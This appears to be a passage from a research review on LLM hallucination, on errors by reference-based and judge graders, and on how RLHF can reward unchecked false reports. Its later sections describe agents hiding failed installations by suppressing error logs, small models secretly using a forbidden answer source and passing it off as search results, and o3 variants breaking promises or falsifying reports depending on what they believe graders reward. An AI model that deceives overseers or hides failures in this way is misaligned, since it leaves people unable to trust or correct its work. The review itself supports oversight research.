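|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | about 69% | 11% |

The third row is probably the most useful for someone who can't check the answers. It shows the chance that a definite answer is wrong, excluding partial answers, and that chance is more than three times as high for the model that knows more.

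The figure in the last row can rise as a model improves, so comparing models on it requires care. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent. If a later version gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10, its rate is 69 percent, even though it makes fewer false statements. The questions it still fails are also likely to be harder.

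How often a company's models guess when they don't know the answer can change a good deal. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions mainly to accuracy. About a year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy and guessed much more often than Gemini when it did not know the answer.

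AA-Omniscience does not sort its questions by obscurity, so it can't show whether models guess more about obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 other short questions. Some were about real but little-known artworks shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often about the real ones.

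The researchers' explanation, similar to the earlier account of half-familiar names, is that a real but obscure title leaves a faint trace in the training data, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. Fabrication therefore does not necessarily fall steadily as documentation improves.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *u* be the share of questions in an area that a model can't answer correctly, and *g* the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is *u* × *g*. The numbers in this example are invented:

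| Subject | Can't answer (*u*) | Guesses wrongly (*g*) | Wrong answers (*u* × *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Real but obscure | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Famous | 10% | 90% | 9% |

More documentation always reduces *u* here, but it also makes the model more willing to answer, so wrong answers are most common for subjects with a moderate amount of documentation. If a test gives models no real chance to abstain, as with the unfinished sentences Cheang and colleagues used, *g* stays near 100 percent at every level of documentation and only the steady fall in *u* is visible. A test made up entirely of fictitious items can make a model look cautious even if it often invents facts about real people about whom little has been written.

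### Medical codes

Some studies find that popularity has little effect, or an unexpected one. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate phrases in hospital discharge summaries into codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 68 summaries, the test set of a larger dataset. A code counted as a hallucination if it was not in the March 2025 US edition. The catalogue is a nearly ideal reference record because a computer can immediately check whether a code exists.

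Even when the researchers marked the exact phrases to translate, between 14 and 19 percent of the codes did not exist. The rate of invented codes was hardly any higher for rare concepts than for common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and this rate was −0.04, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means the rate falls in a perfect straight line as frequency rises. Frequency accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the rate between concepts.

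The result is less surprising given how the researchers measured frequency. They counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, where doctors write words rather than SNOMED codes. The phrases for which models invented the most codes were mainly short abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCH. A model needs to have learned which code goes with each term, and it may rarely have seen the two together even when the term is very common. It may have read "MCV" many thousands of times and seen its code only a few times.

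Two other features of the analysis would push the correlation towards zero. Many concepts occur only once or twice in the test documents, so their individual hallucination rates are very rough. A few concepts are far more common than the rest, which makes a straight-line correlation a poor way to detect an effect that might be concentrated among the rarest. Born and colleagues did find slightly more hallucinations for more specific concepts, which they think training data covers less, but that correlation was also weak, at 0.09.

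Codes are easy to fabricate because they have a recognisable form. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most of the tests, more than 99 percent of the malformed codes failed this check, so the models had produced numbers that looked right but could never have been valid. When the models chose from five real codes supplied by a search, invented codes almost disappeared. But the models did not always choose well, and most phrases in the documents still went without a correct code.

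A real code can also be wrong. With the phrases marked, Opus chose the correct code 45 percent of the time. About 14 percent of its codes did not exist, and the other 41 percent were real codes for something else. The correlation with frequency concerns only the nonexistent codes, so popularity might still affect the larger group of errors. The 45 and 41 percent figures are less certain than the count of nonexistent codes, because many of the reference answers came from a commercial product sold by the researchers' own company. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their product in accuracy comparisons with the language models.

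### Choosing between two scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of confusion between similar people that Tong and colleagues had described. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two scientists except for one fact that ruled one of them out. Four model families, each with two levels of reasoning, had to choose the right scientist without searching the web.

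Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate may be low partly because another Gemini model helped write the questions. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

Many of the errors occurred even when the model could recall the relevant facts. The researchers also asked the models about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both simpler questions correctly in 76 percent of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. Across all the models, at most 5.5 percent of errors occurred where the model got both simpler questions wrong.

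Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the incorrect candidate was the more famous scientist, although they had expected that models might choose the more famous name. They scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of the person's Wikipedia article. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.2 percent of the time when the incorrect candidate was the more famous one, and 13.5 percent of the time when that candidate wasn't. All eight settings showed the same pattern. Questions with at least one scientist in the top 1 percent for fame were also easier than the rest.

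This counts against the idea that models give a wrong name because it is famous, but it is compatible with more errors about obscure people. A model can rule out a candidate only if it has learned that the decisive fact does not fit that person, and it is more likely to have learned this about someone famous. For example, if a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, a model with even basic information about Einstein can exclude him. Using a similar statement to exclude a little-known colleague would be harder.

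The task also differs from ordinary fabrication because the model chooses between two supplied names instead of producing one. Hu and colleagues say their study doesn't cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain.

The results on codes, scientists and citations are easier to reconcile if documentation is treated as a property of individual facts rather than whole subjects. A blood test can be well known even if its code is obscure, and a paper's title can appear often online even if the contents of its third table rarely do. Page views, citation counts and mentions in hospital notes measure attention to the subject, so they predict fabrication well only when that attention also makes the particular fact appear more often. No study here counted how often each fact appeared in the training text of a leading commercial model, so this explanation remains untested where it would matter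 most.

As in most factual tests, almost all of these questions had answers on record, so the results are little help in judging subjects where the overseer has nothing to check against. But Hu and colleagues did measure how much a record helps with detection, by testing several ways to spot wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Given one right and one wrong answer, methods that used only the model's internal activity or signs of uncertainty identified the wrong one between 53 and 66 percent of the time. A checker that could compare the full profiles of both scientists did so 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers had built the questions from those same profiles, so the checker's record was complete and, as far as the questions were concerned, correct.

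## How graders err when the reference answer is missing or wrong

A checker with the full profiles of two scientists can easily tell which one fits a description. Most overseers have less information, and few have time to read thousands of answers, so they use a grader. The grader may be a program that compares each answer with a key by fixed rules, or a second language model, which researchers usually call a judge. It can work from a reference answer, its own knowledge, or evidence it finds by searching.

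### Grading with a reference answer

A program that grades by fixed rules can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. One question in the physics benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The key gives √6*P*/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity, and the benchmark's program gave it zero. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 130 apparent model errors from the two physics benchmarks that use such programs, and in 88 of them the model was right and the program was wrong.

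Judges handle differences in form better. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50 percent. At least two people checked every label. A widely used rule-based program scored 67 percent overall and only 52 percent on questions with free-text answers. The best judge scored 96 percent when it had the reference answer.

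A grader with an answer key can still reject right answers that the key omits. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 answers to short factual questions. Exact matching against the list of accepted answers rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42 percent) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of those 48 were paraphrases, and others revealed gaps or mistakes in the list.

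A separate dataset contained 26 factually correct answers that its own labels marked as incorrect. Judges that saw only the reference list gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with facts from a search gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

A different problem arises when a question has many good answers, because a good answer can include a true detail that the reference answer leaves out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge a reference summary to help it find errors in other summaries of the same text. The judge then flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

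### Grading without a reference answer

Yan and colleagues also ran their test without giving the judges the reference answers:

| Judge | Accuracy with the reference answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |

Without the references, eleven of the twelve judges scored between 5.6 and 19 percentage points lower, and the smallest judge did no better than guessing with or without them. Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors without them. Most of these were logic and mathematics problems, which a judge can sometimes solve for itself, but it can't work out a fact such as the name of a village schoolmaster.

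In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to a question that it would get wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions and answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark and collected 1,200 responses from six models. Three people marked each response, and then five of the models acted as judges.

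The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human graders when it had to choose between a right and a wrong response. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What GPT-4o had as a reference | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
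| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

These figures come from the paper's first version. In a 2026 revision, the middle row is 0.86 and 0.16, which makes the contrast slightly larger. The right-hand column is less certain, with margins of 0.10 to 0.17.

If GPT-4o answers a question wrongly and then uses that answer as its key, a response with the same mistake looks right, which explains the middle row. A human-written answer removes most of the problem, because the judge only has to compare two texts. With human-written answers, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the human graders more than GPT-4o did without such answers (0.56 versus 0.47).

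All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones could answer more of the questions, and so grade more of them without a reference, but some questions would still be too hard for them. A judge without a reference therefore adds little to the overseer's record on subjects the judge hasn't learned.

The mistakes also tend to be false passes. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotators on a subset of the answers. This bias matters more than random error because grading more questions won't average it out.

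### When a search finds nothing

Searching lets a grader look beyond the key. HALLUHARD's judge, for example, looks up the sources that a model cites. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that runs a search for every question but relies on the result mainly when an answer doesn't match the reference list:

1. If the answer matches the reference list, FactForm accepts it unless it contains a false statement about the thing asked.
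2. Otherwise it consults a short note based on Wikipedia passages. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence what the search finds.
3. If the note doesn't settle the matter, a language model relies largely on its own knowledge.

On new questions, FactForm was much less likely to reject right answers than a judge that saw only the reference list. Its average error on right answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for that judge, where 1 would mean every right answer scored zero. Its average error on wrong answers was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. Searching reduced false fails but added some false passes. The third step goes back to grading without a reference.

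A search can support a claim, contradict it or find nothing about it. Many graders count "not found" as false. Whether that is reasonable depends on how complete the record is.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims in some area, of which 800 are true, and the record never supports a false claim. If the record contains 98 percent of the true facts, a search will miss 16 true claims and all 200 false ones. Only about 7 percent of the missing claims are true, so "not found" is good evidence of fabrication. The record for court citations is nearly this complete. If the record contains only 30 percent of the true facts, the search will miss 560 true claims and the same 200 false ones, so about 74 percent of the missing claims are true. A grader that counts them all as false will report a failure rate of 76 percent when the real rate is 20 percent.

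This kind of grading penalizes a model for being right about something few people have written down. A model that correctly names the schoolmaster listed in a parish register loses a point, just as it would for inventing a name. It would score better by keeping to facts that are easy to look up.

Marking an answer wrong because the judge is uncertain causes a similar problem. In Feng and colleagues' development tests, 79 to 89 percent of the answers that judges declined to grade were correct.

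Feng and colleagues also measured the harm such mistakes can do when a system uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to show. They used exact-match grades to choose rules for turning that confidence into a decision, then compared those rules with simply trusting the stated confidence. At a threshold of 80 percent, the chosen rules accepted about 57 fewer right answers and rejected only about 8 more wrong ones for every 100 answers. The rules were far too cautious because the grader had marked so many right answers as wrong. On a second set of questions, the overall loss was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

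"Not found" can also make a grader too lenient if the record is a list of problems. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on internet technical standards. When a new standard replaces an old one, the publisher's index notes the replacement. The researchers wrote answers that cited replaced standards and gave judges the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. They then removed half of the replacement notes from the index and told the judges what it now showed, which was "in force" for any standard whose note was missing.

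| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the documents alone | Caught with the damaged index as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though they still had the evidence they needed. Changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the index was incomplete, every judge except Gemma regained most of the catches they had lost, but the warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still valid.

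The test covers only one collection of documents and 24 removed links, but it shows that a judge can treat a missing entry as proof that nothing has changed. Adding such a judge to a database gives an overseer little more than the database alone.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer can do more harm than a missing one. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges' agreement with people was 0.69 when they were given human-written references, 0.46 when given none and 0.21 when given the altered ones. A reference from an unrelated question did no harm (0.50), perhaps because it was obviously irrelevant.

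Judges don't always follow a wrong reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade by the reference they were given. In one example, the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and a plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

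When reference answers to science questions were randomly swapped, GPT-4o's grades agreed with the reference only 49.8 percent of the time, down from 98.5 percent with the original references. It often rejected responses that matched the new reference exactly. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. Reasoning before the verdict also seemed to help. One Qwen model fell to 49.3 percent, while its reasoning version fell to 85.2 percent. Plausible swaps generally caused smaller drops.

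Lee and colleagues traced the failures to conflicts with what the judge had learned in training. When they swapped in an answer the judge itself would have given, its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell more when the new name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one.

Ignoring the answer key counts as an error in this experiment, but it could be useful if the key were wrong. It would be harmful if the key were newer than the judge's training data. A judge that had learned that China was the most populous country might reject "India" even after somebody had corrected the key.

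The results of the two experiments are consistent with each other if a judge is more likely to overrule a reference answer when it has learned a strong alternative. Wrong reference answers would then do the most damage on obscure subjects, where a judge has learned little that could contradict them. Neither study tested this directly, because Lee and colleagues varied the fame of the substituted answer rather than how well documented the question's subject was.

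Reference answers are wrong often enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They found that 15 of the 40 answers (37.5 percent) were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Human experts also write faulty questions and keys. CMT-Benchmark contains 50 problems in condensed matter physics, all written by specialists. Ansari and colleagues' physicists reviewed every problem, including those that models had solved, and found a wrong reference answer or a defective question in 30 of them. Repairing 29 problems and dropping one raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy from 61.0 to 87.2 percent under the same grader, which means its measured failure rate had been about three times too high.

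As models improve, a disagreement with the key increasingly suggests that the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. After the experts corrected their own solutions, all but one of the model's answers turned out to be right, and even the remaining problem involved some play on the terms in the question. If four of the experts' solutions had been wrong, for instance, the original key would have given a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 2 percent.

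Rechecking the answer key whenever a strong model disagrees with it is a sensible way to find false fails. It can't find false passes, because when a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer matches the key and nobody rechecks it. An overseer who rechecks only disagreements will therefore only ever raise the score.

### Errors that graders share with models

Using several judges can help when there is no answer key, but how much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 30 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 2.7 percent of wrong answers. If they all miss the same answers, the figure is still 30 percent.

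A language model acting as a judge is likely to share some errors with the model it grades. Both learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misleading associations and lack the same facts. A judge that confuses two scientists, for example, may accept an answer that confuses them too. Using a human judge instead helps only if that person has other sources of knowledge, which is less certain when they rely on a model for help.

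*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how much graders' errors overlap. A specialised grading model made 92 errors on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. On those items, three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. In another comparison, the middle verdict of the three judges repeated 73 of 84 errors that a specialised grader had made with high confidence. On several grading tasks, that middle verdict never beat the best single judge.

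Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. The gap was particularly large when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as one.

When graders all contradict a human label, they may share a mistake, or the label may be wrong, as the experts' solutions were in TheoPhysEval. Someone has to check the disputed items to find out which. The figure of 55.8 percent could therefore include some cases where the judges were right.

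These studies also did not sort the errors by how well documented the subject was. Shared errors are plausibly most common on obscure subjects, where every model was trained on the same few sources or none, but this is an inference.

Unsolved problems have no reference answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics and uses other models to evaluate the results. The same model came first under every evaluator, but the paper acknowledges that evaluators may share errors and that their agreement doesn't show how often they wrongly accept or reject a solution. A formal proof can settle a mathematical question because a computer can check each step without knowing the answer in advance, but most factual questions have no equivalent check.

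### How grading errors distort a failure rate

False passes make a model look better than it is, and false fails make it look worse. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of people who had the official answers and the relevant legal texts. The figures are shares of all answers:

| | People marked it right | People marked it wrong |
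|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed it** | 61.2% | 0.9% (false passes) |
| **Judge failed it** | 10.8% (false fails) | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of the answers, but it failed 37.9 percent of them, while people failed 28.0 percent. The difference of 9.9 points is the share of false fails minus the share of false passes. The judge was often too strict with correct answers that left out some detail.

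If the two kinds of error had been equally common, the reported failure rate would have been exactly right, even though the judge had graded many individual answers wrongly. An accurate failure rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is fit to decide which answers a user should see.

The effect of a given judge also depends on the model. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *p* the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and *q* the share of right answers that it fails. The reported failure rate is

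*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*q*

In the legal example, *p* is about 3 percent and *q* is 15 percent. If the same judge graded a model that was wrong only 2 percent of the time, it would report a failure rate of almost 17 percent, and nearly nine tenths of those failures would be false.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased when a judge is more reliable on some parts of a test than on others. Gaps in the reference record create this unevenness. Suppose a model is wrong 5 percent of the time on a well-documented subject. The legal judge will report a failure rate of about 19 percent. Now suppose the model is wrong 30 percent of the time on an obscure subject for which the judge has no reference. If the judge passes 60 percent of the wrong answers and fails only 5 percent of the right ones, it will report a failure rate of 15.5 percent.

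The numbers for the obscure subject are invented, but the direction of the errors matches what Kranti and Vajjala found. The model is six times as likely to be wrong about the obscure subject, yet the grades make that subject look safer. An overseer relying on these grades, with only one expert available, would assign them to the wrong subject.

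## How training rewards false reports about what the overseer cannot see

Grading errors do more harm when developers use the grades for training, because a false statement that the grader passes then earns a reward.

### When a false report pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could push failures into the gaps in a record. Suppose an AI system has failed at a task and can either admit it or claim success. An admission earns 0 points, a false claim that the overseer accepts earns 1, and a false claim that the overseer detects costs 4. If the overseer detects a share *d* of false claims, the average score for making one is

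(1 − *d*) − 4*d* = 1 − 5*d*

This is positive whenever *d* is below 20 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for guessing under a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers, except that the chance of escaping detection replaces the chance of being right.

Suppose overseers detect 90 percent of false claims about a well-documented subject and 30 percent about an obscure one, and that at these rates false claims lose points on average on both. If the next generation of models is more convincing and both detection rates halve, to 45 and 15 percent, false claims start to gain points on the obscure subject. On the well-documented subject, they don't gain points until the rate has halved twice more, to about 11 percent.

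A harsher penalty can deter false claims, but it can also deter true ones. If overseers detect 5 percent of false claims, the penalty must exceed 19 points before a false claim loses points on average. If they also wrongly reject 6 percent of true claims, a true claim loses 0.2 points on average under a 19-point penalty, so the system scores highest by making no claims about the subject. If overseers detect nothing, no penalty can deter false claims.

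The model depends on five premises, and some have much more support than others:

1. The reward follows the overseer's verdict and not the truth. This is true by construction whenever a person or a judge does the grading.
2. Overseers detect fewer falsehoods where the record is thin. Judges do grade much worse without a reference answer, but the evidence for this comes from answers to questions, not reports about actions.
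3. Gains and penalties are the same everywhere. This is only a simplification, since a developer could penalize some kinds of false claim more heavily.
4. Training can produce different behaviour where detection is low. There is some indirect evidence for this.
5. Better models lower detection everywhere, and overseers don't catch up. This is the least tested premise. Better models also make better judges, which could raise detection.

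The AI system doesn't have to intend anything, since training also reinforces a false claim that slipped through by luck.

### An overseer who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of what happens when an overseer sees only part of an agent's work. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the main model towards outputs the second model scores highly.

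Each run of the agent has a true return *G*, the total value of everything that happened. The overseer sees only part of the run, such as a log file, and uses it to estimate what might have happened and how likely each possibility is. The run's apparent return *H* is the average of the true returns of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the overseer believes each one is.

The gap between the two can go either way:

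- The overestimation error is *H* − *G* when the run looks better than it was, and 0 otherwise.
- The underestimation error is *G* − *H* when the run was better than it looks, and 0 otherwise.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both measured against a reference agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference agent and looks better to the overseer. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done. The supervisor is better informed, but the meeting is less valuable because it leaves no time to plan the next step.

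Their main theorem compares the best possible agent with a worse one that looks best to the overseer. According to the theorem, the worse agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any agent, the average of *H* − *G* equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The agent that looks best has a higher average *H* and a lower average *G* than the truly best one, so its average *H* − *G* must be larger. That can happen only if its average overestimation error is higher or its average underestimation error is lower. Given how the two agents compare on *H* and *G*, the first case is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

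The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the overseer provides unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the agent that looks best. It also assumes that the overseer prefers the better-looking run more reliably as the difference in *H* grows, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic, since real people are less consistent. Finally, it assumes that the overseer doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. An overseer who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the agent correctly on average, even without seeing anything. The theorem doesn't apply if the best agent also looks best, so a gap in the record doesn't guarantee a bad outcome.

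### The software installation

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a package called CUDA. It earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for a working CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Hiding a failure loses it another *r* points, because the user would rather know.

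If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or CUDA failed and the agent hid it. Let *q* be the probability that the overseer gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (1 − 5 − *r*) = 1 − *q*(5 + *r*)

An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever 1 − *q*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, which means whenever

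*q* < 5/(5 + *r*)

With *r* = 5, the threshold is 50 percent. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the overseer gives only a 20 percent probability to a hidden failure:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as it looks to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses any errors | 1.0 | 5.0 |
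| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 |

RLHF would select the second row, which is deceptive inflation. If the overseer's suspicion rises to 60 percent, suppressing errors appears to be worth only 3.0, and RLHF would select the honest first row instead.

An overseer can also be too suspicious. If CUDA installs successfully only 20 percent of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. But a suspicious overseer values the resulting log, which has no CUDA output, at −5. An agent that tries CUDA with full logging averages −1 and looks better, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent makes a bad attempt only so that the overseer can see what happened.

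In simulations of this example, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted. The simulations used a tiny artificial world and a simulated overseer, so they confirm the mathematics but can't show how often commercial models behave this way.

### When the overseer's blind spots are known

A natural remedy is to give the training system information about what the overseer can't see. The system would then infer what the overseer values from their preferences and beliefs, instead of treating a preference for a log that shows no errors as a preference for hidden failures.

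Lang and colleagues prove that this can still leave several answers. In the installation example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value, 11. In the example both are worth 11, but the feedback would be the same if success with suppressed messages were worth 111 and success with full logging were worth −89. A training system that settled on the second pair of values would teach the agent to suppress messages, even with a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs and unlimited feedback.

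In other cases the ambiguity disappears. In a second example, successfully installing the package NumPy leaves no log entry by default. The feedback there determines the values of all outcomes, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which agent is best. Lang and colleagues also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values.

In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the version that accounted for the overseer's blind spots found it in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left more than one possible answer. The method also needs the overseer's beliefs as an input, and nobody has a list of these for real people reading real logs.

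### Showing the grader more

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelling beliefs by adding a monitor that sees everything the agent did. The monitor is a language model that looks for deception and cites the evidence. A second model, the verifier, checks each accusation. If the accusation is confirmed, the monitor gains points and the agent loses points. If it is unfounded, the monitor loses points. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by misleading the overseer and the verifier's errors are small enough that correct accusations still score higher than incorrect ones.

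In one of their tests, SearchQA, three small models answered questions by searching. They also had access to a source of correct answers that the rules forbade them to use. The table shows how often they used it:

| Share of questions on which the model used the forbidden source | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| After training on the outcome alone | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
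| After further training with a fixed monitor | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| After further training with a monitor that also learned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After training on the outcome alone, the models presented forbidden answers as ordinary search results on 5 to 15 percent of questions. Rule-breaking was much more common than false reports about it. With the learning monitor, the models answered 38 to 47 percent of questions correctly without the forbidden source, compared with 16 to 33 percent before any of this training.

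The evidence is weaker in Li and colleagues' other tests. In one, users questioned agents playing professionals with something to hide, such as a past mistake. After training for task success, deception rose from 88 to 93 percent in Gemma but fell from 81 to 77 percent in the smaller Qwen model and from 69 to 31 percent in the larger one. These results contradict their statement that such training drove deception to nearly 100 percent in all their tasks. Training on the outcome alone doesn't always increase deception, even when the overseer can't see everything.

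SearchQA also doesn't isolate the effect of what the grader sees. The learning monitor brought more information, a new penalty and an opponent that adapted to the agent. The fixed monitor had the same access to the agent's work and was much less effective, so access alone was not enough. A cleaner experiment, which Li and colleagues didn't run, would train two copies of a model with the same grader and penalties but let the grader read the log in only one run.

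### What models believe about their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) varied what a model believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies on invented articles and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped.

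In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on which documents it had read. The documents affected the early version much less. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

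This is the best support here for the incentive model's fourth premise, that behaviour can come to depend on what gets past a grader. It is indirect support, because Højmark and colleagues changed the grader's supposed preferences, not its access to information. A model that tells the truth only when it believes honesty earns a reward might stop telling the truth when it believes nobody can check, but they didn't test that.

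### Human evaluators after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story but only three minutes to decide. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The problems had 34 tests on average, but a program needed to pass only the two simplest to earn the training reward. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

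Training made the models more convincing but hardly more correct. People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On programming problems that the model got wrong both times, acceptance rose by 18 points. The share of all programs that evaluators misjudged rose from 31 to 46 percent. Some of the trained models' programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

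A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, and by GPT-4o's assessment about 87 percent of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

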